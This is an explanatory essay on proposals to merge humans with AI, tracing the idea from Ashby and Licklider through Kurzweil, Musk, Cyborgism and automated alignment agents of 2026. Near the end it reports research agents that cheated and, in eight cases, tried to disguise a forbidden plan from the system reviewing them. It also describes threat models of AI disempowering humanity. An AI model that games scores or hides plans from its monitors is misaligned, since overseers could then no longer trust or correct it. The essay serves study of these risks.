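# Merging humans with AI as a route to superintelligence

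## What merging with AI means and where the idea came from

Merging with AI is the proposal that people could keep pace with machines more intelligent than themselves by linking their own thinking to those machines. The link might run through a screen and a microphone, or through electrodes in the brain. Supporters expect that a person with a close enough link could leave the detailed thinking to AI systems, still set the goals, and so remain a match for an AI working alone. Critics expect the person to contribute less and less, until human involvement only slows the AI down.

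A hybrid here means a human and AI systems working as one decision-making system, with or without an implant. Pure AI means an AI system with no human taking part in its thinking. The dispute is about how a hybrid would compare with pure AI once pure AI is superintelligent.

### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The definition excludes a program that can only play chess, even one that beats every grandmaster. It doesn't restrict what the intellect is made of, so a hybrid of human and AI could qualify.

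Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people can do work that other animals cannot.

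A hybrid's prospects depend on which form of superintelligence it has to match. The collective form suits it well, since a person directing a thousand AI systems is already a collection of intellects. Speed is harder to match. Bostrom puts the peak rate of a biological neuron at about 200 cycles a second and that of a modern microprocessor at about two billion, a gap of seven orders of magnitude. This comparison overstates the chip's advantage, because a brain runs a vast number of neurons at once, but an implant would not make those neurons any faster. On quality, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever reach a human insight. If a superintelligence is as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs, the person inside a hybrid might be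 unable to follow most of what the hybrid is thinking.

An intelligence explosion is a feedback process in which more capable minds build still more capable minds, faster and faster. The philosopher Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits the basic argument to the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, its successors could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He also thought that human survival depended on building one early.

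Good wrote about machines, but a human-AI hybrid would start the same feedback process if it could design better AI and then incorporate it.

### Degrees of merger

"Merger" covers arrangements that differ a good deal, and an argument that holds for one of them may fail for another. In order of closeness:

1. A person uses AI tools. The person asks a question, reads the answer and decides what to do with it. Between questions, nothing passes.
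2. A person and AI systems are in constant exchange. The systems receive much of what the person sees, writes and says, and they return suggestions or finished work all day long. Everything still goes through eyes, ears, voice and hands.
3. A person has a reading implant. Signals go from the brain to a computer without any muscle moving, and the computer's answers come back by screen or loudspeaker.
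4. A person has a two-way implant. The device also stimulates the brain, so that some of the computer's output arrives without passing through the eyes or ears.
5. A mind does most of its computing in artificial parts. Memory, calculation and much of the reasoning run on hardware, and the living brain is the smaller partner.

AI tools are ordinary products, and constant exchange with AI is becoming one. Patients in clinical trials have moved cursors and typed using implants that read brain activity, and a few have had devices that also send back a sense of touch. Nobody has the kind of mind described last in the list. The best-known advocates of merging, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, mean the implanted forms.

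Uploading, also called whole brain emulation, is a separate proposal to scan a brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it as software. An upload has no living brain, so it avoids the central difficulty in the merger debate, which is how to connect slow tissue to fast machinery. A person who merges keeps a working brain and adds to it, and the arguments about hybrids concern what that brain can still contribute. The two proposals are not perfectly distinct, because a mind that replaced its biological parts one by one would end up very close to an upload.

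### How a brain-computer interface works

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that records brain activity, stimulates the brain, or does both. Recording is usually called "reading", and stimulation is usually called "writing".

Reading brain activity works because neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses, and electrodes can pick up the resulting changes in voltage. Electrodes can sit on the scalp, on the surface of the brain, or within the tissue. They record finer detail the closer they are to the neurons, but placing them on or in the brain requires surgery. Researchers must then train software to interpret the recordings. In a typical session, they ask the user to try to move a hand left, then right, then up, while a computer records which pattern of activity goes with each attempt. Afterwards, the software can take a new pattern, estimate which movement the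 user intended, and move a cursor accordingly. It can recover only what its training has linked to a pattern, such as an intended movement or an attempted word.

To write to the brain, the device passes small pulses of current through its electrodes, which makes nearby neurons fire. The user sees a flash of light or feels a touch on the finger, depending on the region stimulated. The cochlear implant works on the same principle. It gives some deaf people hearing by stimulating the auditory nerve, though they need time to learn to hear speech in the signals. Writing a sensation is much easier than writing a thought, because each electrode excites many neurons at once and nobody knows which pattern of firing would convey, say, the conclusion of a proof.

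The bandwidth and latency of such a link are easy to confuse. Bandwidth is how much information the link carries per second, and latency is the delay between a question reaching the human and the human's answer coming back. Suppose two people can communicate either by telephone or by a courier who brings a crate of books each morning. Averaged over the day, the courier delivers far more words per second than anyone can speak, but a question sent by courier gets no answer until the next day, while the telephone brings one in seconds. A bigger crate would not shorten the wait. Similarly, an implant might carry much more information out of a brain without shortening the time the brain takes to decide.

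Bandwidth can refer to raw signal or to information that a person can use, and the raw figure is usually much larger. Vinge's early estimates show the gap. He thought a link of only 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise only pick items from menus. He considered it feasible because the brain's ability to learn would make up for imprecisely placed electrodes. Plugging into the optic nerve might offer a raw capacity of about a million bits per second, which doesn't measure how much a person could understand, and it would take over a channel already used for seeing. Vinge thought adding a fast channel alongside the existing senses would be vastly harder. He wrote that putting a grid of receivers into a fully developed brain would not be enough, and he suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains might wire themselves around the grid as they grew.

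### From Ashby to Vinge

Intelligence amplification is the use of technology to raise what a human can think and do, as opposed to building an independent artificial mind. The phrase goes back to the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, an early figure in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) began with a comparison to physical power. A workman who supplies about a tenth of a horsepower can control machinery of a thousand horsepower, amplifying his power ten thousand times. Ashby wrote that the same ratio for thinking would give "an I.Q of a million". He was serious about the mechanism, but the number is a figure of speech, since IQ ranks people against one another and a score of a million has no meaning.

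Ashby held that solving a problem comes down to selecting the right answer from all the possible ones. Selection, unlike energy, seems easy to multiply. In his example, a man needs a plumber and knows of two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is one bit of selection, because there are two options. His secretary then finds Green's number in a directory of 50,000 others, which is 15.6 bits (2^15.6 is about 50,000). The employer's one bit of selection has led to 15.6 bits of selection by someone else. For society at large, Ashby imagined that people would name the result they wanted, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed and fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and a machine would search for a form of organisation that produced it.

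Ashby's idea already contained the central thought of the merger proposal, that one high-level decision, which settles a great deal of detailed work, can direct far more thinking than the person who makes it could ever carry out. His demonstration device, the homeostat, had four connected units, each with a needle. When the needles strayed from their central positions, the device tried one random setting after another, from a stock of about 300,000, until all four were stable at the centre again. Ashby chose the goal, but he had not foreseen which settings would work and took no part in the search. By present usage, the first intelligence amplifier was therefore a plan for pure AI rather than a hybrid.

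The psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed, in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, a very close coupling of brains and computers. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. His evidence was a record of his own working hours in 1957. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on finding information, calculating, plotting graphs and otherwise getting into a position to think. He admitted that the sample was inadequate. Even if the figure is right, a computer that did all of that 85 per cent instantly would have made Licklider only between six and seven times as fast, because he would still have had to do the remaining 15 per cent himself.

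Licklider also saw that delay could ruin the partnership. He described a commander trying to direct a battle with a computer of the day. The commander formulates the problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and receives twenty feet of printed numbers next week, after the battle is over. The computer runs for less than six minutes in that time, and most of the rest is human preparation and waiting.

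Licklider described people as flexible but "noisy, narrow-band devices", and he was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. Before then, he expected a period in which people and computers together would make the main intellectual advances. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do little significant military thinking alone before 1980. Licklider took this to leave about 15 years for using the symbiosis, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

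Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, turned the idea into a research programme. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he aimed to increase people's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. He observed that people affect the world only through limited motor channels and learn about it only through limited sensory ones. Present-day advocates of implants start from the same observation and want to bypass those channels, whereas Engelbart wanted to improve what people do with them through better concepts, notation, working methods and electronic aids.

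Vinge connected this tradition to superintelligence. He listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhumanly intelligent, and biological improvement of the brain. He expected one of them to succeed between 2005 and 2030. He thought intelligence amplification was very likely easier to achieve than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans and engineers would only have to build on the result. He supported this conjecture mainly with analogies from biology. Even if it is correct, amplification might not reach the same level of intelligence as pure AI.

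Vinge had hoped to find that amplification was also clearly the safer route, but he did not. He wrote that amplified individuals might form a sinister elite. They would also keep an evolved tendency to treat competition as deadly, whereas a mind built from scratch might be gentler than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon".

The early literature leaves two questions open. The first is whether a human-AI hybrid could match a pure AI, and keep matching it after the interim period Licklider described. The second is whether such a hybrid would make the world any safer.

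## The case that people linked to AI could match a superintelligence

The case for a human-AI hybrid extends the bargain between Ashby's employer and his secretary, in which one small choice set off a much larger search. If machines do more and more of the searching, a person's few choices could direct an ever larger amount of thinking, perhaps as much as a superintelligence can do. The strongest version of the argument has five premises, the last of which is also its conclusion:

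1. Machines can take over lower-level thinking, such as the calculating, searching, drafting and checking that fill most of a working day.
2. Handing this work over frees a person to decide at a higher level of abstraction. A decision's level of abstraction is how much detailed work it settles, so choosing a research goal is higher than choosing a line of code.
3. People can repeat this move without reaching a ceiling. Whenever machines master the level at which people now decide, people can move up to another.
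4. Engineers can make the link between person and machine fast enough for the person's decisions to arrive in time.
5. A hybrid therefore gains whatever its AI gains, and a person linked to a superintelligent AI is part of a superintelligent hybrid.

This list is a reconstruction. Each advocate discussed below relies on some of these premises, but none combines all five into one argument, and some reach the conclusion in a different way.

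The argument is quite strong because a hybrid contains an AI. A person with nothing to add can accept the AI's answer, so the hybrid should do no worse than the same AI working alone, apart from the time the person takes. Under premise 4, that time is small. Under premises 2 and 3, the person still has something to decide. Without premises 2 and 3, a hybrid might equal pure AI only because the person had stopped taking part.

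Premise 3, that the improvement has no upper limit, is the most ambitious of the five. The 15 per cent of his time that Licklider could not hand to a computer limited his gain. According to premise 3, that 15 per cent contains routine work of its own, which a later machine could do. If each round of improvement left him with 15 per cent of the work that remained before it, and the machines worked instantly, two rounds would make him about 44 times as fast, and three rounds nearly 300 times. The gain has no upper limit as long as there is always another round.

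### From machine code to directing agents

Programmers, for example, have already moved to higher-level work several times. The earliest programmers wrote machine code, the numerical instructions that a particular processor carries out. To add up a list of prices, they had to tell the processor to fetch a number from memory, add it to a running total, move to the next number and repeat until the list ended. From the late 1950s, programmers increasingly used compilers, programs that translate a more readable language into machine code. They could then write one line asking for the sum, and the compiler would produce those instructions. Programmers gave up deciding where in memory the total should go, and used the time to write bigger programs.

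Language models added another level. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil pointed out that GPT-4 and Gemini could turn instructions in ordinary language into code, which he thought greatly lowered the barrier between people and machines. AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps by themselves, go further. A person can ask an agent for a working online shop, and the agent chooses the programming language, writes the files, runs the tests and fixes what fails. The person decides what the shop should sell and whether the result is good enough.

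On a personal website, the entrepreneur Shai Magzimof writes of giving AI more instructions, not fewer, as it gets better, because a more capable tool makes more projects worth attempting in a day. Magzimof compares the work to management. This is one enthusiast's report, but it is what premise 2 predicts.

Programmers have moved from writing machine code to using compilers, then language models, then agents. Each time, a machine took over a layer of detail, and each decision the programmer made determined more of the result. Premise 3, that such moves can continue without limit, is an extrapolation from examples like these.

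The policy writer Dean Ball comes closest to stating the abstraction argument outright. In *Humanity's Next Leap* (2024), an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he expects everyone to have an AI assistant with expertise in every technical field, then the equivalent of a company of ten, then a hundred, then a thousand. Each person would be like the chief executive of a vast organisation that works around the clock and has no internal politics. What people could do would depend on the number and quality of their goals, and on their charisma, ambition and personal connections, rather than on technical skill. Ball believes that people would work "at an elevated level of abstraction", though he adds that nobody knows exactly what that means.

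Ball supports this with the history of writing. Before people could write, they could not look back at their earlier thoughts, so they must have found long chains of cause and effect very hard to work out. Writing made new kinds of thought possible, which its inventors could not have foreseen. Ball suspects that AI will do something similar. If he is right, the fact that nobody can name the level above choosing goals does not count against premise 3, because nobody before writing could have described a written proof either.

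Ball's claims are weaker than the five premises. He expects limits on how intelligent each AI worker can become, and much looser limits on how many there can be, so the superintelligence he has in mind is closest to Bostrom's collective form, the one that suits a human director best. For the link itself, he favours devices outside the skull. He imagines an AI system that detects the connections between ideas in a user's mind, turns them into a prompt, and has another model research and write the user's essay in a few seconds. But he allows that a better user interface might be enough. On premise 5, he says we have no idea whether any of this will let people keep pace, only that they may well lose their primacy if they do not try.

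### Kurzweil's larger neocortex

Ball's chief executive oversees a staff of AI workers. Kurzweil instead wants AI to become part of the brain, and his argument starts from a theory of how the brain works.

Kurzweil holds that people think with the neocortex, the thin, folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. In a 2014 TED talk, *Get Ready for Hybrid Thinking*, he described it as about 300 million modules, each of which learns and recognises a pattern, arranged in levels of increasing abstraction. A module near the bottom responds to the crossbar of a capital A. It signals a module for the whole letter, which signals a module for the word "apple". Signals also travel downwards. Once the "apple" module has received A, P, P and L, it makes the modules for E more sensitive, so that they will recognise a badly written one. About five levels higher, a module might recognise from a fabric, a voice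 and a perfume that Kurzweil's wife has entered the room. Ten levels above that are modules for irony and prettiness.

Kurzweil's most useful remark for the merger debate is that these top modules are not especially sophisticated, and that the complexity lies in the hierarchy beneath them. On this theory, people can make an abstract judgement, such as that a comment was ironic, with little further processing because lower levels of the brain have already done an enormous amount of detailed work. This gives premise 2 a possible basis in the brain.

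Kurzweil wants to add to this hierarchy. He told Ira Flatow, in Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), that people do not get smarter because the brain has a limited size. The cloud, meaning computers that people use over the internet, has no such limit, and by his account it gets twice as fast every year for the same money. His timetable has three main dates:

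- By 2029, computers will be able to do anything a human can do. He first made this prediction in 1999.
- In the 2030s, people will connect the top layer of the neocortex to the cloud, a prediction that appears in COSM's *Tech pioneer Ray Kurzweil we will merge with computers by 2045*, a report of one of his talks.
- Around 2045, layers of virtual neurons in the cloud will have given people millions of times the computing power of their own biology. This is the event he calls the Singularity.

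The first date comes from a graph of how many calculations per second one dollar buys, adjusted for inflation. Kurzweil's figures run from 0.000007 in 1939 to 135 billion for the most recent machine. He estimated that matching a human would take about a trillion calculations per second, and read off the year the line would reach that level. This method gives a date for cheap computing but not for a connection to the brain, which also depends on surgery, materials and neuroscience.

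Kurzweil relies most heavily on premise 5, that the hybrid gains whatever the AI gains. If the artificial neocortex belongs to a person's mind, every improvement to it improves the person, and nobody is left behind. He expects people to enhance their thinking fast enough to adapt to the change as it happens. He also expects thinking to change in kind, and in Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013) he invited readers to imagine what a further expansion of the neocortex would permit "qualitatively". He added that artificial neocortex would compute faster, keep backups and be able to download new knowledge.

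He offers less support for premise 4. In remarks to the journalist Steven Levy, reported by NAB Amplify, Kurzweil acknowledged that connections to the brain need to be faster and said he believed they would be by the 2030s. He told Flatow that phones are "a little slow" and that people would like thoughts to appear in the brain without any typing. He does not explain in these remarks how the living part of the brain, whose neurons would run no faster than before, could keep up with the part in the cloud.

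The abstraction argument and Kurzweil's theory also put the person at different levels. In premise 2, the person moves up and machines fill in the levels below, whereas Kurzweil would connect the cloud to the top of the neocortex, so that machines add levels above a person's most abstract current thoughts. In his theory, motivation comes from below. He explained in the TED talk that the old brain, which predates the neocortex, still provides people's basic drives, and that the neocortex redirects them, so a drive for conquest might lead someone to write a poem or create an app. A person with a larger neocortex would presumably still be motivated by the same ancient drives but have far greater means of pursuing them.

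### Musk's third layer

Musk has a similar view. The fullest account of it is Tim Urban's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (Wait But Why, 2017), which draws on conversations with Musk about Neuralink, his brain-implant company.

Urban's own story begins much like premises 1 and 2. People handed the work of their legs to horses and then vehicles, of their arms to factory machines, and of memory to books and computers. Machine labour freed enormous amounts of human time and energy for inventing new things, including better machines. Thinking is the last kind of work left to hand over. Earlier machines were mindless, so they belonged to their makers without question, but Urban thinks a machine that thinks better than any human might not be content to serve as an extension of one. He therefore concludes, with Musk, that people's one good option is to be AI, rather than that they will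 direct such machines from a higher level.

Musk explains what this means by describing the mind in layers. The limbic system, a set of older brain structures, produces emotions and drives, and the cortex does the reasoning. An AI system connected through an implant would be a "tertiary layer", related to the cortex as the cortex is to the limbic system. In Musk's words, "It's not some thing that you offload to, it's you." Urban points out that people say "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry". Likewise, someone whose AI layer had just solved a problem would say "I got it", and a disagreement with the AI would feel like being in two minds.

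That sentence sets Musk apart from Ball. Premise 1 is about offloading, and Musk says his tertiary layer is something else. He reaches premise 5 in one step, because if the AI is you, you can do whatever it can do. He does not need premise 3, because the person does not have to supply endless higher decisions, just as the limbic system does not have to process algebra for the cortex to serve it. The argument depends entirely on the step from "connected to me" to "me", which Musk supports mainly with the comparison to the limbic system. Urban describes grasping the idea one night, then confusing both himself and a friend when he tried to explain it the next day.

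### Why Musk and Pugnet want a faster link

Musk thinks that whether the AI becomes part of you depends on bandwidth. He was already saying in 2016 that people were "bandwidth limited", according to the interview quotations collected in Musk Wiki's *Human–AI symbiosis*. In a 2024 conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he estimated that a person's output, averaged over a whole day, is less than one bit per second, which comes to less than 11 kilobytes a day. He supposed that an AI might communicate at terabits per second, and said that for the AI, dealing with a human would be "like talking to a tree". At one terabit per second, it would send in one second what a person at one bit per second would need about 32,000 years to send.

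Musk draws two conclusions from the comparison. The first is that the AI would go ahead by itself, since waiting for the person would be pointless. He told Urban that the more separate an AI is from people, the more likely it is to turn on them. The second is that even an AI that wanted to serve people would struggle to do so, because, like trees, they would have so little means of showing what they want. He stresses output in particular because he thinks AI could follow humanity's collective will better if people could express it much faster.

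A faster link would help only if people have more to send than they can currently express. Musk argues that they do. A speaker must compress concepts into words, which come out at what he calls an incredibly low data rate. The listener then has to decompress the words while guessing at the speaker's state of mind, and loses detail in the process. Musk's example is a bouquet of flowers, which a person can picture clearly in a moment but would need many words to describe even roughly. Two people with implants, he says, could exchange the concepts themselves without compressing them. His case for premise 4 thus assumes that most of the delay comes from speaking and typing, and that people think much faster than they can do either.

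Even a fast link could leave a person well short of sharing in everything the AI can do. Urban and Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, distinguished four levels of access to knowledge in the cloud:

1. The person asks for a fact, and the answer appears as text in the mind's eye.
2. The person asks for a fact and a second later knows it, as if recalling it from memory.
3. The person knows any fact at the moment of wanting it, and cannot tell whether it came from the brain or from the cloud.
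4. The person understands something complex, such as *Moby Dick*, as deeply as if they had read it and thought about it.

Naam thought all four were possible given enough time, but that the fourth would take a very long time, if it ever came. Premise 5 says that "the hybrid gains whatever the AI gains". If this means that the person comes to understand what the AI has worked out, the premise seems to need something like the fourth. It needs only the first on a weaker reading, where the person can obtain the AI's result without necessarily understanding it.

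Urban also put it to Musk that a computer would still think far faster than even a person with an implant covering the whole brain. Musk agreed, but replied that increasing bandwidth by orders of magnitude would make things better and was "directionally correct", though it would not solve every problem. This is a rather modest defence of premise 4, because it leaves open whether any link would be fast enough for a person to keep up with a superintelligence.

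He was clearer that he did not want digital superintelligence to get too far ahead before people could merge with it. In 2017 he thought people without disabilities might be using such interfaces in about 8 to 10 years. Naam thought it might be 50 years before people had implants for any reason other than disability, and hoped he was wrong.

*Phase Lock* (Pugnet, 2026), a manifesto published in October, discusses the same theme, calling it "the bandwidth problem". Saturnin Pugnet uses the phrase more broadly than Musk does, to mean that AI is becoming more capable while people's ability to direct, understand and govern it is not keeping up, partly because they still steer it with keyboards, screens and clicks.

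Pugnet distinguishes two ways of keeping AI in line with human purposes: alignment-by-control, which constrains the machine from outside, and alignment-by-integration, which couples human values and intentions directly to the machine. Pugnet expects control to work for the next few years but holds that only integration will last. In Pugnet's account, people can set the terms of their integration with AI only during a "Phase Lock Window," before AI becomes too powerful to steer. After it closes, Pugnet writes, people will be permanently out of the loop.

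Pugnet would integrate people with AI through brain-computer interfaces, which would provide a wider channel, a blueprint for AI, and training data. The brain can serve as a blueprint because it is an example of the kind of intelligence Pugnet wants engineers to build. Developers now train AI on what people write and do, and the AI has to infer from this what people want. Pugnet suggests that AI could learn human intentions and values more directly from recordings of many brains. This also addresses Musk's worry about the tree, because a person does not need to send as much to an AI that already has a good idea of what they want. Pugnet relies on premise 4 for the wider channel, but training on brain data could help even if no individual ever managed to answer an AI quickly.

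### Altman and Phoenix on merger as the alternative to rivalry

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, started from what would happen to people who did not merge, whereas Musk and Pugnet start from what people could do with the connection. In *The Merge* (2017), he argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He assumed that superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces would all arrive unless humanity destroyed itself first. He therefore thought that a merge was "probably our best-case scenario", since it would put everyone on one team. The alternative he described was for humans to be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and then has no further role.

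Altman thought the merge had already begun and would be gradual. He wrote that phones tell people what to do and when, that social media feeds determine how they feel, and that search engines decide what they think. People then improve the algorithms that affect them, and the two evolve together. These examples show people and machines growing closer, but in all of them the machines influence the people. Premise 2 instead requires people to make decisions that the machines carry out.

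Altman said nothing in the essay about levels of abstraction or the speed of the link. He left the form of the merge open, suggesting that people might plug electrodes into their brains or just become very close friends with a chatbot. He gives people a reason to want premise 5 to be true, but does not defend the premises that would make it true. Eight years later, in a June 2025 post described in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*, he still expected the merge to happen slowly. On 1 May 2026, according to The Nation (2026), he said that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. That aim is compatible with a merge but does not require one.

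D. Scott Phoenix, an entrepreneur who spent years building AI, made a biological version of the argument from rivalry at the TED conference in Vancouver in 2026. His talk, *Why humans should merge with AI*, centers on major transitions, in which separate entities stop competing and form a new whole, as when molecules became cells, cells became bodies, and individuals became societies. His main example, as the video-summary service Recall outlines it, is the origin of complex cells. About two billion years ago, bacteria that had evolved photosynthesis filled the world with oxygen and caused a mass extinction. That crisis led to a merger of cells that produced the mitochondrion, which supplies complex cells with energy. Mitochondria descend from bacteria that another cell took in and did not digest. Phoenix believes that the merger of humans and AI will be the next such transition, and urges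 people to "eat the AI".

The analogy supports premise 5 in a general way. A complex cell can use all the energy its mitochondria produce, and it gained abilities that neither ancestor had. The analogy does not draw on premises 2 and 3, since the host cell did not direct its mitochondria by making increasingly abstract decisions. It also does not bear on premise 4, because the two partners in the ancient merger were both living cells that worked at broadly similar speeds, unlike neurons and microchips.

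Phoenix also expects competition to drive people to merge with AI. In remarks reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society (2026), he told the audience that one of their coworkers would get an implant first, and that they would hold out for a while, as they had with the smartphone, but eventually give in because "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with". Implants may well spread through an office this way, but Phoenix is comparing workers who have implants with workers who don't. A worker with an implant could always outperform colleagues without one and still be no match for an AI working alone.

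## The case for close partnership without implants

Some advocates of a close merger see no need for the implants that Phoenix expects. They think people and AI systems can combine their thinking through language, software and institutions, much as people already do with one another. If they are right, premise 4, that engineers can make the link fast enough, depends on better interfaces and working methods rather than electrodes.

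### Cyborgism

*Cyborgism*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2023, is the most detailed proposal of this kind. Connor Leahy of the AI alignment company Conjecture coined the word. The proposal's aim was to speed up alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, before an AI became powerful enough to take control of the future from humanity.

A cyborg in this sense is a person without implants who works with a language model through specialised tools and knows the model well enough to predict roughly how it will respond. Both do some of the thinking, but only the person's preferences direct it. The opposite arrangement is to tell an AI to write and send a letter of complaint, then wait for it to finish, because the AI makes all the choices in between. Ball's chief executive delegates in this way. *Cyborgism* therefore departs from premise 2 by keeping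 the person close to the detailed work instead of moving them up a level.

The essay recommends base models, which are trained only to predict how a text continues. Given the start of a story, a base model continues it. Companies usually train such a model further so that it answers questions and follows instructions. In 2023, base models were poor substitutes for a human researcher. They did not pursue goals, lost track of long documents, were unreliable on facts such as the current date, and produced erratic output.

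*Cyborgism* opposed correcting these flaws. A model without them would be an autonomous agent, and the essay predicted that such agents would disempower humanity by default. It also predicted that agents would be of little use until shortly before they became dangerous, leaving researchers very little time to benefit from them. The flaws could even be advantages if a person supplied the direction. A model with no goal will follow any line of thought, and a model that forgets can look at a problem afresh, which people find hard. When its output is erratic, a person can pick out the few excellent passages from the many bad ones.

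Janus, a pseudonymous researcher, described in an appendix how this worked with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Janus had built a program called Loom, which displays a model's alternative continuations as a branching tree. A session went roughly like this:

1. Janus put the problem into a setting that the model could continue, such as a story, an instruction manual or a comment thread.
2. The model wrote several continuations of the same passage, usually fewer than five but sometimes more than a hundred.
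3. Janus chose one, and sometimes added half a sentence or a single word.
4. The model continued from there, and Janus chose again, usually within a paragraph.

The largest tree ran to about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch to about 300. Janus wrote very little of this text and steered mostly by choosing, which is a new form of Ashby's selection. Picking one of five continuations supplies about 2.3 bits of selection, and picking one of a hundred supplies about 6.6. Enough choices in a row could steer a long text in almost any direction, though Janus found that a person could control only a limited number of its features at once. The person also has to read the rejected passages, so a bigger batch gives more control but takes more time.

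Janus wrote that GPT-3 was too weak to help much directly with alignment research, and that the main benefit was a better understanding of how language models behave. The essay's longer-term goal was a "neocortex prosthesis", similar to Kurzweil's but built first from software and models tuned to each user. The hardware, to be added last, consisted of eye-trackers, augmented-reality displays and sensors that record brain activity, such as scalp electrodes.

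*Cyborgism* listed three ways the plan could fail. First, it might not help much, since most of the evidence was anecdotal. Second, it might produce agents after all, because usefulness and agency tend to go together. A missile that corrects its own course is more useful than one that is merely well aimed, and a record of a person's choices is good data for training a system to make those choices itself. Third, other researchers could use the same tools to make AI more capable, which the essay described as the weakest point of its case. It expressed willingness to keep some tools secret or shut the project down.

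Readers raised two further problems in the comments. One predicted that the human would be the bottleneck, and would have been very surprised if research sped up by even 50 per cent. Another thought nobody knows how to tell whether a person still controls a cyborg they have become part of. The second objection is more damaging, because the safety argument depends on only the human steering. Janus chose only among continuations that the model had generated.

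### What the agents of 2026 can do

Developers worked on the flaws. In early 2026, a staff member at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. A month before, the best model METR had measured, Claude Opus 4.5, could complete about half of the software tasks that take a human engineer five hours. The writer had guessed that the task length would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but soon decided that this was too low.

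Agents now also do some of the research that *Cyborgism* proposed that people steer. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, built agents that outperformed human researchers on the open alignment problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, then tested whether agents could reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception and telling users what they want to hear.

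For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a way to train the bad behaviour out of a small model, ran the training for about half an hour and received a score. It then started a new session with a memory file of what it had already tried. The file largely solves the old problem of models losing track of long tasks, because the model does not have to keep two days of work in its context.

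For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on their own ideas. They covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two sets of runs did about equally well.

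This last result is the hardest to reconcile with *Cyborgism*, which expected machines to lack the direction that humans could provide. But it does not test Janus's method, in which a person makes a choice at every paragraph, whereas here the researchers only supplied an idea at the start. They also could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. People had also chosen which behaviours to work on and how to measure them.

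How much that choice matters depends on the kind of research. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates experiments from conceptual work, such as deciding what alignment means and how to measure it. He expects conceptual work to be harder to automate because it has no reliable signal of progress. *Cyborgism* described alignment research as wordy, philosophical and often out of touch with reality, so it was mostly about conceptual work. Agents have made its assumptions outdated for experimental research, but much less clearly for conceptual work.

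Its warning about agents with hidden aims has also held up fairly well. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in eight of those the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the system reviewing it. None of those eight reached the top three on its leaderboard.

Some advocates of partnership still prefer human involvement at every stage. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) argued that AI built to do research with people would reach superintelligence faster and more safely than AI that improves itself. The agents' results are evidence against the claim about speed, at least for work that a computer can score. *Building AI Research Fleets*, a post from January 2025, instead imagined each researcher supervising a fleet of specialised agents, which would send reports and ask for guidance, so that "the prompter will become the prompted".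 The researcher would have a role like that of Ball's chief executive, without the close control that made a cyborg safe in the original proposal.

### How long a partnership stays useful

*Cyborg Periods*, an essay by the ACS research group from later in February 2023, treats partnership as a stage that a field passes through. A field's cyborg period is the time during which human-AI teams outperform both humans alone and AI alone. Fields reach it at different times, and some might skip it or never leave it.

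| Stage | Who performs best | Best use of a $1,000 budget | Examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human period | Humans | All of it on human work | Alignment research, high-level decisions in organisations |
| Cyborg period | Human-AI teams | Some on each | Visual art, programming, trading |
| AI period | AI, with or without a human | All of it on AI | Chess, go, shogi |

The budget test comes from a comment under the essay. The commenter agreed that adding a person should never make a team worse, but thought this was true only in an idealised case. A person whose advice is worse than the AI's 99.9 per cent of the time does harm by interfering unless they can recognise the other 0.1 per cent. The person also costs money, so the test is where the next dollar is best spent. In a cyborg period, it is worth spending some of the budget on both humans and AI even if the price of either changes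 tenfold, whereas in an AI period, moving a single dollar from AI to humans makes the result worse.

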